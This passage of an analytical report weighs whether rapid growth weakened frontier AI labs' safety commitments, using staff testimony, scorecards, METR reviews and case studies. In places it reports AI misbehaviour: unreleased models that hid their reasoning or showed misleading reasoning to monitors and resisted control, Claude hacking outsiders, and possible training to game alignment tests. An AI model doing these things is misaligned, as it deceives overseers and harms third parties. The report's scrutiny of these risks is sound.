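In April 2025, Todor Markov and eleven other former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief supporting part of Musk's case. Markov, who by then worked at OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, also submitted a declaration arguing that OpenAI had used its Charter to attract and keep idealistic staff, but that the Charter did little to restrain the company. The other signers said that OpenAI's leaders had often cited the non-profit's control when recruiting.

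Rosie Campbell testified that she lacked options after OpenAI closed AGI Readiness. Her testimony is narrower than Markov's and easier to trust, because she was describing her own choices. None of the three established that OpenAI shortened a particular test to make money. Musk also owns a competing lab, and his lawyers naturally looked for witnesses who would help his case.

### Press interviews

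In a May 2025 CNBC report, republished by Newsio, more than a dozen AI professionals described a shift from research to products at Meta, Google and OpenAI. Some were former employees with direct knowledge of the companies. They said that staff faced ever tighter timelines and felt they couldn't risk falling behind.

The best first-hand detail came from Meta. Former staff said managers had told researchers at its FAIR lab to work more closely with product teams, and people familiar with the matter said the generative AI group had taken computing power and staff from the lab. These accounts show how a company can move resources without announcing it, but they concern exploratory research more than safety tests. James White, one of the most critical people quoted on safety, worked for a company that sells security audits of AI models. He could compare models from several labs, but he had no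 inside knowledge of their deadlines and had a business reason to stress the danger.

In November 2026 Axios published a more alarming account, for which Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely, because the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and some thought training should stop altogether.

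Two dozen people are about 0.3% of the two companies' combined staff, on the latest available figures, so the interviews can't show how common these views are. But only a small group works closely with unreleased models, and two dozen could be a large part of it. Mills doesn't say how many of the sources had used the models themselves.

Other evidence supports parts of the account, including that OpenAI had difficulty monitoring Astra's reasoning and that it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Six days after the article appeared, Anthropic announced its six-week delay.

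Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The cancelled and delayed releases are some evidence against that fear. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good objection to keeping the strongest models in-house.

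### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

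OpenAI announced that an investigation had found that three safety researchers it had fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

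The fired researchers gave more specific accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it had fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she said she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

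In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that Wang had once opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes. They denied leaking information about Astra to a news site. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. They said he had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

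Both sides agree that the dispute is about information, and the researchers confirm that they worked closely with outsiders. But OpenAI refers to clear policies, while the researchers mostly refer to the company's norms and write that OpenAI was developing rules for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". Someone can follow a company's norms and still break a written rule. Outsiders would need the rules as they stood in September and the messages the researchers sent to judge the case, and neither is public.

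Balesni's explanation is an inference, because the researchers can testify to what OpenAI told them but not to what its managers privately thought. OpenAI knows its own reasons but has withheld the details, which makes its account almost impossible to check. It may have good legal or privacy reasons for withholding them.

In an earlier, partly similar case, OpenAI dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He later said he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers after removing the sensitive parts. He had also complained to the board about security, but OpenAI said this didn't lead to his dismissal. The two disputes could mean that OpenAI punishes critics, or that safety researchers break confidentiality rules more often because they share more with outsiders than other staff do.

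The dismissals may discourage other staff even if OpenAI was right to make them, because employees don't know what the three did wrong. They also put at risk Altman's public commitment, made on 12 September, to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The three researchers worried that OpenAI would use their case to restrict METR. Outsiders can check this commitment more easily than the reasons for the dismissals, since METR can report what access it gets.

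### What staff say about deadlines, delays and growth

Staff accounts are most consistent about deadlines. CNBC's interviewees described the same pressure that testers had described to the Financial Times a month earlier, and OpenAI managers have since written that release cycles have become much shorter. Critics and managers agree that work got faster but disagree about whether better methods made up for the lost time.

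There is much less evidence about who could delay a launch. The employees who spoke to Axios assumed that executives would decide, which matches the written policies. In 2024 Jan Leike complained about compute for research, and Coxon described general pressure. Hardly anyone outside the Financial Times and GPT-4o cases has described asking for more time before a launch and being refused. This may be because it seldom happens, or because confidentiality agreements cover such conversations.

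In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), Ivan Vendrov, who had a junior role at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, is unusually open about this problem. He says he concentrates on emotionally intense moments partly because he can share them without going against the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. He wrote little down at the time and gives only the gist of conversations. Memoirs written under such terms will naturally contain more about a company's mood than about its release decisions.

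Three former Anthropic employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most early employees came from the AI safety community, and many also came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and came to see AI as a neglected danger. Anthropic told Nolan that it remains true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center".

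Staff figures suggest that a typical Anthropic employee is new. The company had a little over 2,000 employees in late 2025 and about 5,300 a year later, so at least roughly 60% of its current staff joined within that year. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that half of Anthropic's employees have been there for less than about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Most of these newer employees would have arrived after the company dropped its pause commitment. This doesn't mean they care less about safety, and the former employees' accounts don't establish that new hires caused any change in policy. The founders and Karnofsky, a long-standing advocate of such policies, were responsible for the 2026 rewrite.

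Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*, reports that Amodei spends up to 40% of his time on culture and tries to avoid "corpo speak". That is a large commitment from a chief executive, but it doesn't show whether a new engineer would feel free to object to a launch.

Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what researchers could publish about AGI's risks, and described a "chilling effect" on such work. His claim is more specifically about growth than a claim that the company lost its idealism, because a small research group has no lobbying department. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

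### Staff who stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with much of Coxon's warning but stayed at the company. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but didn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. He and Coxon seem to largely agree on the facts but disagree about whether a worried researcher does more good inside the company or outside it, so neither Coxon's departure nor Hubinger's decision to stay is strong evidence of how the company behaves.

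Others have defended their employers more fully. Heidecke defended OpenAI's shorter tests. Joelle Pineau, who was leaving as head of Meta's FAIR lab, told CNBC that Meta still strongly supported exploratory research, and her successor, Rob Fergus, agreed. These managers could see more of the company than a typical researcher, but they were defending decisions they or their colleagues had made.

Karnofsky, a current Anthropic employee with a strong incentive to make the company look good, admitted there was pressure over its risk assessments. His admission is more specific than anything in Coxon's resignation or the Right to Warn letter.

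In July 2026, 1,171 current employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. It says every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signers, about a tenth of the company's staff in late 2025. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed.

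The request is strong evidence that people inside the labs believe competition limits their choices. It has too many signers, including the people in charge, to be dismissed as the view of a few unhappy former staff. But the idea that no company can safely slow down alone also suits executives who would rather not slow down, and signing a request to the government required very little of them.

### What witnesses stand to gain or lose

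People who are unhappy with a company's approach to safety are more likely to leave, and people who have left can talk more easily. Journalists also return to people who have talked before. At least four of the Right to Warn signers also joined the 2025 brief in Musk's case. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, appears in both CNBC's report and Fortune's article on Anthropic. Adding up the people in different letters and articles would count some of them more than once.

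Adler was also better placed to observe some of the things he describes than others. He can describe OpenAI's safety testing from experience, but when he told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed", he was relaying their opinions of a company he hadn't worked for. He has since co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, so he has a professional interest in the subject as well as expertise.

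Financial incentives mostly discourage staff from speaking out. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth $232 billion in total. That averages about $44 million each, or at most about $17 million for the other staff if the total includes the seven co-founders' shares. Most employees probably have much less than this, because early staff tend to hold the largest stakes. Staff other than the founders could sell no more than 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, so they still depended heavily on the share price. Someone with $17 million in shares would lose $850,000 if a public warning cut the price by 5%.

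Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, told NPR that stakes of this size could affect how staff approach safety decisions. At the listing, Amodei answered such worries by promising to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe.

Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, which makes it hard to accuse him of seeking money. He still held OpenAI shares, but he criticised that company just as strongly. Kokotajlo had also been prepared to lose most of his wealth. Their sacrifices are good evidence that they were sincere, though they don't make either man's forecasts more accurate. People with families or debts may have seen the same things and decided they couldn't afford to speak.

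## Outside assessments: how the companies score against their promises

Employees know their own company well but can seldom compare it with its rivals. Several outside groups have tried to compare the companies by asking the same questions about each one. Their scores are useful for ranking companies at a particular date, but are much weaker evidence that a company's conduct got worse as it grew.

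### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues checked what sixteen companies had done about the eight commitments they made to the White House. Fifteen signed in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. A company got a point for each indicator that its own published documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on about 76%. The whole team discussed the rest.

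One indicator comes from the promise to empower trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a product. To get the point, a company had to name such a team and show that it gave the team enough resources, or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did so. They built trust and safety checks into their launch preparations and let their teams use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI missed this point and four others, so it scored 25 out of 30, or 83.3%. It might have raised its score to 86.7% by publishing a single web page describing its team's powers, without changing anything inside the company.

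Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports because they thought it fairer to let each company control the evidence about itself. As a result, their method couldn't detect a problem like the Superalignment team's shortage of chips.

OpenAI still came first. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7% and Meta 66.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, and the average was 53.3%. xAI was not among the signers.

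The companies did best on watermarking, averaging 92.2%, but half of them made no image or audio models and so met the commitment without doing anything. The other eight averaged 83.9%. A company that makes only text models could automatically get all four watermarking points, which make up 13% of the total score.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, but their scores for individual companies fit the lower figure. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. Some signers mostly don't develop models, and others may have good security but prefer not to describe it, since the details could help a thief.

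Larger companies didn't score worse. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. This is weak evidence against the idea that commercial size by itself makes a company neglect its promises, although a big company can also afford more staff to document its work.

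These scores can't show a decline, because Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, on evidence published up to 31 December 2024. That evidence predates the biggest changes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic made to their wording on pauses. A low score also doesn't prove that a company broke a promise, because only one of the eight commitments required the companies to publish anything about their models' safety.

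### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, published its first AI Safety Index in late 2024, grading six companies, and has published three more editions since. A panel of outside experts reads evidence on each company, including any survey answers the company sent. The experts grade each company from A to F in six areas, and the institute averages their grades.

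The July 2025 edition covered seven companies. Hardin (2025) explains in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* that OpenAI moved up partly because it had published its whistleblowing policy and given the institute information. The panel worried that competition was leading companies to give safety less priority or define it too narrowly.

The December 2025 edition added Alibaba. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that scores for current harms fell considerably, largely because of incidents involving ChatGPT. The reviewers recommended that OpenAI do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among its users. They found that none of the eight companies had a robust strategy for controlling AI smarter than people.

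For the latest edition, in July 2026, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The Future of Life Institute gave the five labs covered here these grades:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C | D | D |
| Overall, July 2026 | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
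| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so these grades don't reflect the Hugging Face attack, the release of GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's six-week delay.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. They called this "moving goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The policy texts support the finding for the first three companies. It is harder to confirm for Meta, because in December 2025 its framework still contained the promise to stop. The reviewers may have been judging a later version, since Meta updated its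 framework before the July edition.

The Future of Life Institute also reported that the same four companies had once banned military uses of their models and gradually lifted the bans between 2024 and 2026. The bans weren't part of the frontier safety frameworks, but lifting them opened a large market, so the reversal is relevant to how growth affected the companies.

### Whether the grades show a trend

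The institute prints each company's previous grade beside the new one, which may lead readers to look for a trend, but a small difference in score can change the letter. A C+ starts at 2.3 on the institute's scale and OpenAI scored 2.28, so its fall from C+ to C may have been as small as 0.02 points. Assuming all seven reviewers graded every area and the areas counted equally, OpenAI would have kept its C+ if three reviewers had each raised its grade in one area from C to C+.

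The panel also changes, and only four of the seven reviewers in July 2026 had served on the July 2025 panel. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give the evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether the four who served both times changed their minds. A company can also raise its grade by answering the survey, as OpenAI partly did in 2025.

The overall grade also doesn't reliably show when a company weakens its promises. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, between two editions, and stayed at C+. Meta's grade rose in the same edition that criticised its pause pledge. Because the grade is an average, improvements in other areas may have offset these weaknesses, but a reader who saw only the grades would miss the most important change to any company's promises in those months. The written findings are better evidence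 because readers can check them against dated documents.

### Objections to the index

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long favoured aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that its panel includes prominent people who are very worried about advanced AI. One of them, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, gave dire warnings at a UN conference the week the grades came out. Reviewers who thought AI less dangerous might well have given higher marks, especially for existential safety, where no company scored above a D+. It is less obvious that the panel's views would favour one lab over another.

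Mistral, the French company that came last, objected that the method penalises open models. Its customers can download the weights and add the safety controls they need, and it told Axios that openly examined models are a check on "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". This is a reasonable complaint about indicators that assume the developer controls how people use a model, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no full safety framework when Meta, which has also argued for open models, has a framework. The institute advised Mistral to publish one.

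The institute is also cautious about Chinese companies. Hardin notes that self-governance and information sharing are less common in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI, so its companies have less need for voluntary promises.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Reviewers who rely on public documents and surveys can't easily tell whether a company's case for the safety of its models is sound. METR has had a better chance to judge, because Anthropic has repeatedly shown it confidential material.

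METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. METR (2026) was more critical the following May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but it agreed because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

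Anthropic published its next *Risk Report* (2026) in August. Its argument about misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, has eight main claims. These include that Anthropic's models probably can't hide strong abilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophic harm from other kinds of misalignment. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its filters for chemical and biological weapons, which had lasted eleven months before it noticed and hadn't appeared in any of the outside scorecards.

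In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's verdict on the misalignment argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no cuts, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

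Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards or its training of the models, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based partly on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

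Anthropic replaced its pause commitment partly with a promise to publish these reports. It has kept that promise, and outsiders have learned a good deal from the reports. But if the risk is low mainly because the models are weak, the reports will become less reassuring as Anthropic builds stronger models.

METR got much more access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time from models as they stood on 15 July, but it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Three days earlier, Anthropic had warned investors only that it might soon meet its definition of dramatic acceleration.

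METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair safety reason, but a company would also want to hide such information from its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table describing the important evidence it had to leave out. The November team saw far more than the October reviewers, who had one document they could discuss freely, but it had to ask readers to take much of the evidence on trust.

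METR also depends on the labs' cooperation, which could make it reluctant to criticise them. Its October review was hardly timid, though.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic listed its shares, the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the signers objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected that Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment in February. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

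The statement is an opinion, and the number of signatures shows only that many people share it. It doesn't necessarily contradict the AI Safety Index, in which Anthropic came first with a C+, because the best company in a weak field can still be unsafe. The two criticisms are not entirely independent, because Max Tegmark, who signed the statement, chairs the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index.

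Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered many of the same complaints the month before, in a long reply to Encode's Nathan Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Calvin had listed nine reasons he doubted the company, including $500 billion in compute deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and the loss of the pause commitment. Amodei replied that the compute deals and research spending were ordinary business, and that the change to the safety policy gave the company flexibility it needed. He conceded that Anthropic had handled some other matters badly, including a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders.

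Amodei then gave his own list of things Anthropic had done for safety in the past year that were "very costly to us commercially". They included its support for SB 53 and its strong filters against biological weapons. He thought these far outweighed Calvin's list. Mowshowitz accepts that they cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks other considerations compelled it to act in several cases.

Both lists are selective, and neither man set out in advance what would count as a safe company. Amodei's list does include real sacrifices, which are stronger evidence than published documents. But most of them don't show Anthropic keeping a promise it would have preferred to break, so they don't settle whether its written commitments have become less reliable.

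### Measuring change over time

Wang and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute rank the same three companies highest, in a slightly different order. Both assessments reward disclosure, so their agreement may partly reflect which companies publish the most. The assessors also ran into similar obstacles. Wang and colleagues want future commitments to be specific enough for the public to verify, the institute's reviewers want measurable thresholds and independent audits, and METR found Anthropic's evidence too weak for firm conclusions.

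Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk about auditing safety claims, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether they have simply trained their models to do well on those tests.

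An assessor could still measure whether companies keep their promises, which is a narrower question than whether their models are safe. The list of promises would have to stay fixed, including any that a company later withdrew. Suppose a company keeps eight of its ten promises, scoring 80%, and then deletes the two it broke. An assessor using the new list would raise the score to 100%, although the public has less protection than before. Keeping the old list would leave the score at 80%, with two withdrawals recorded.

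Ideally, the same people would score every edition of an assessment. If the panel has to change, new members could regrade some of the old evidence to show how much of any difference in scores comes from the change of panel. The panel should also score what a company publishes separately from what it does, so that a company can't raise its testing score just by writing more about its tests.

Wang and colleagues have made the most useful start, since they published their scores with the reasons for each. Another team could apply the same 30 indicators to evidence from the end of 2026. Some scores would probably rise because of California's SB 53, so the team would have to separate voluntary disclosures from those required by law.

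Conduct is harder to score, because an assessor would need test dates, internal decisions and requests for delay from every company each year, and the right to publish the results. Anthropic's redactions in November show how difficult that is when the company has to agree. The European Commission can demand documents without a company's agreement, but it doesn't have to publish what it finds.

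## Comparing cases: was growth the cause?

Even a reliable yearly score would show only whether a company's promises had weakened, not why. The companies grew enormously while rewriting their promises, but at the same time rivals were catching up, few laws bound the companies, American politics was turning away from regulation, and the early safety policies were running into practical problems. Any of these could have weakened the promises even if the labs had stayed small. It helps to compare companies under different pressures and to look at decisions in which a company gave something up.

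### Four rival explanations

The companies usually point to competition. Anthropic said it dropped its pause commitment partly because careless rivals would set the pace if it stopped. In June 2026 it suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, but only if the other leading labs verifiably took part, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In the race model, labs are also reluctant to stop alone, since a lab with a small lead can take few precautions without losing it.

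Competition explains the timing less well. Anthropic made its firmest pause promise in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of Claude, and withdrew it in February 2026, when the two companies were roughly level. If competition alone decided how much a lab could promise, Anthropic should have been less willing to make the promise when it was behind. A better explanation is that the promise barely constrained Anthropic in 2023, because no model was close to triggering it.

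Competition is also hard to separate from growth. Investors pay for the compute that keeps several labs close together, and close rivals give each lab a reason to raise more money. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) criticises much of that essay but agrees with this line, and describes a few companies racing "to win market share and attract investor cash". On this view, growth weakens promises through competition, so the two aren't really rival explanations.

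The lack of binding regulation explains why companies could rewrite their promises, but not why they did so at that time, since no law enforced the promises when the companies were making them in 2023 either. Where a law does apply, it seems to influence what companies do. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025, then covered manipulation in a document it wrote to meet legal requirements. But California's SB 53, which lets companies decide what to promise, did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment nearly two months after the law took effect.

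Anthropic had also expected governments to step in by the time its models became dangerous. When they did not, Anthropic may have changed its view of what a promise could achieve. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law to block the training or release of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The law would be close to the commitment his company had removed nine months earlier, but would bind every lab.

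The timing of some changes is consistent with political pressure. Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, Google DeepMind softened its wording on pauses in February, and OpenAI rewrote its framework in April. But Anthropic had added its competitor clause in October 2024, before the election, and no official is known to have asked any lab to drop a pause commitment. Politics probably had more influence on military work. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had lifted their bans and were seeking defence partnerships. Such partnerships bring in money, so a commercial motive would also explain them.

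Some rewrites do look like lessons learned. For example, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests because short deadlines had left staff too little time to improve the tests. But a company that was only learning would replace a failed rule with one that worked better and was about as demanding. Anthropic's Risk Reports have been useful, but they demand far less of the company than a pause would. Learning also doesn't explain why Anthropic deleted its promise to plan its finances for a pause, since that promise didn't depend on how well any test worked.

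### Companies under different pressures

Google DeepMind and Meta help test whether dependence on investors led labs to weaken their safety commitments, because neither has to persuade outsiders to fund its next training run. Google pays for DeepMind, and Meta has large advertising revenues. Google DeepMind still softened its pause wording, two months before OpenAI rewrote its own framework. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers think Meta has weakened its pledge too, though the evidence for this is less clear.

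A lab can therefore weaken a promise without being short of money. It also doesn't need to have grown from a small research group, because Google and Meta were huge long before they trained frontier models. This counts against the argument that investors force labs to weaken their promises, but not against commercial motives in general. Google has a search business to defend against chatbots, and a rich parent company may want products as much as any outside investor does.

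Safe Superintelligence is nearly the opposite case. Ilya Sutskever founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. They said its first product would be a safe superintelligence, and that doing nothing else until then would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. By April 2025 investors had put in about $3 billion and valued the company at $32 billion. At least some investors will fund a lab that puts off products for years, which Hermle and Leicht's argument would lead us to doubt.

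Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he might change the company's plan to wait if superintelligence took a long time to build, and that there was value in having powerful AI out in the world. The company was also not among the twelve that METR found to have a safety framework in December 2025, so we can't use it to see how a lab without products treats one. Apart from that plan, it has published few promises that anyone could check.

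DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek's problem was the shortage of advanced chips and had never been money. The lab became known for publishing research papers and model weights, but it got a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. The index's reviewers found that it had no published safety framework or clear channel for whistleblowers, and described its reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity" towards the dangers of highly advanced AI.

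DeepSeek has a research-led culture and patient funding but never made a pause commitment, so those conditions don't automatically produce safety promises. It is weak evidence about the effects of growth, because it had no such commitment to weaken and also differs from the American labs in its government, its access to chips and its habit of giving its models away.

These comparisons depend on very few companies. Only four labs made pause pledges and, according to reviewers, later weakened them. All four were growing quickly or already enormous, they competed with one another, and most of the changes came within about 18 months. We have no example of a lab that made a similar pledge and reached similar capability while staying small. One such example could be more informative than ten more policy documents from the existing labs.

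### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In its dispute with the US military, Anthropic defended a limit somewhat to its own detriment. It had already loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, based on a court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused two days later. In early March the department declared Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days.

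The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, the district court largely sided with Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech, as Nolan reports. In September, the appeals panel upheld the label, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

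The most obvious direct cost was small. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026). Its revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so the whole contract was worth less than four days' revenue. The label put more revenue at risk because it also affected defence contractors and might have scared off other customers. Losing customers worth 5% of revenue would have cost Anthropic about $240 million a quarter. Instead, its revenue more than doubled in the next quarter.

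Anthropic also had commercial reasons to refuse, since its reputation helps it hire. Amodei writes that many recruits join because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Anthropic could have lost some of those people if it had given way on surveillance. But it couldn't know in February that its sales would keep growing, and it kept fighting after it lost in September. So the refusal is fairly good evidence that it will risk money to keep some of its limits.

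Anthropic published the version of its RSP that dropped the pause commitment on 24 February, the same day Hegseth met Amodei. Within three days, it had also defended its limits on Pentagon use. Its size and investors were the same in both cases, so growth alone can't explain why it gave up one limit and kept the other. The likely losses can explain it, because the Pentagon limits put one customer and an unknown number of others at risk, while a pause could have lost Anthropic its place at the frontier.

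The two decisions are also evidence against a simple political explanation, because Anthropic kept the limits that the government had openly told it to remove and dropped one that the government is not known to have mentioned.

### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to offer it to the general public. It gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said its RSP hadn't required it to restrict the release.

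The cost of the restriction is hard to estimate because nobody knows how many other customers would have paid for the model. Anthropic offered the selected organisations up to $100 million in free use, which was about two days' revenue at the time. The lost sales may have been much larger, but its revenue still rose by about $6.8 billion between the first and second quarters.

Commercial motives could explain part of the decision. Anthropic priced Mythos at five times as much as its Opus models, which suggests it was expensive to run. A company with a limited number of chips gives up less by withholding a model like that. The restricted release also advertised the model to some of the world's largest technology companies. A general release could have led to cyberattacks that people blamed on Anthropic.

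The Mythos case is therefore good evidence that Anthropic will hold back a model when no rule requires it, as it did with the first Claude in 2022. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic will do so at great expense. The company also decided for itself when the danger had passed, so the case shows little about whether it would keep a promise it had come to regret.

### OpenAI's pauses in training

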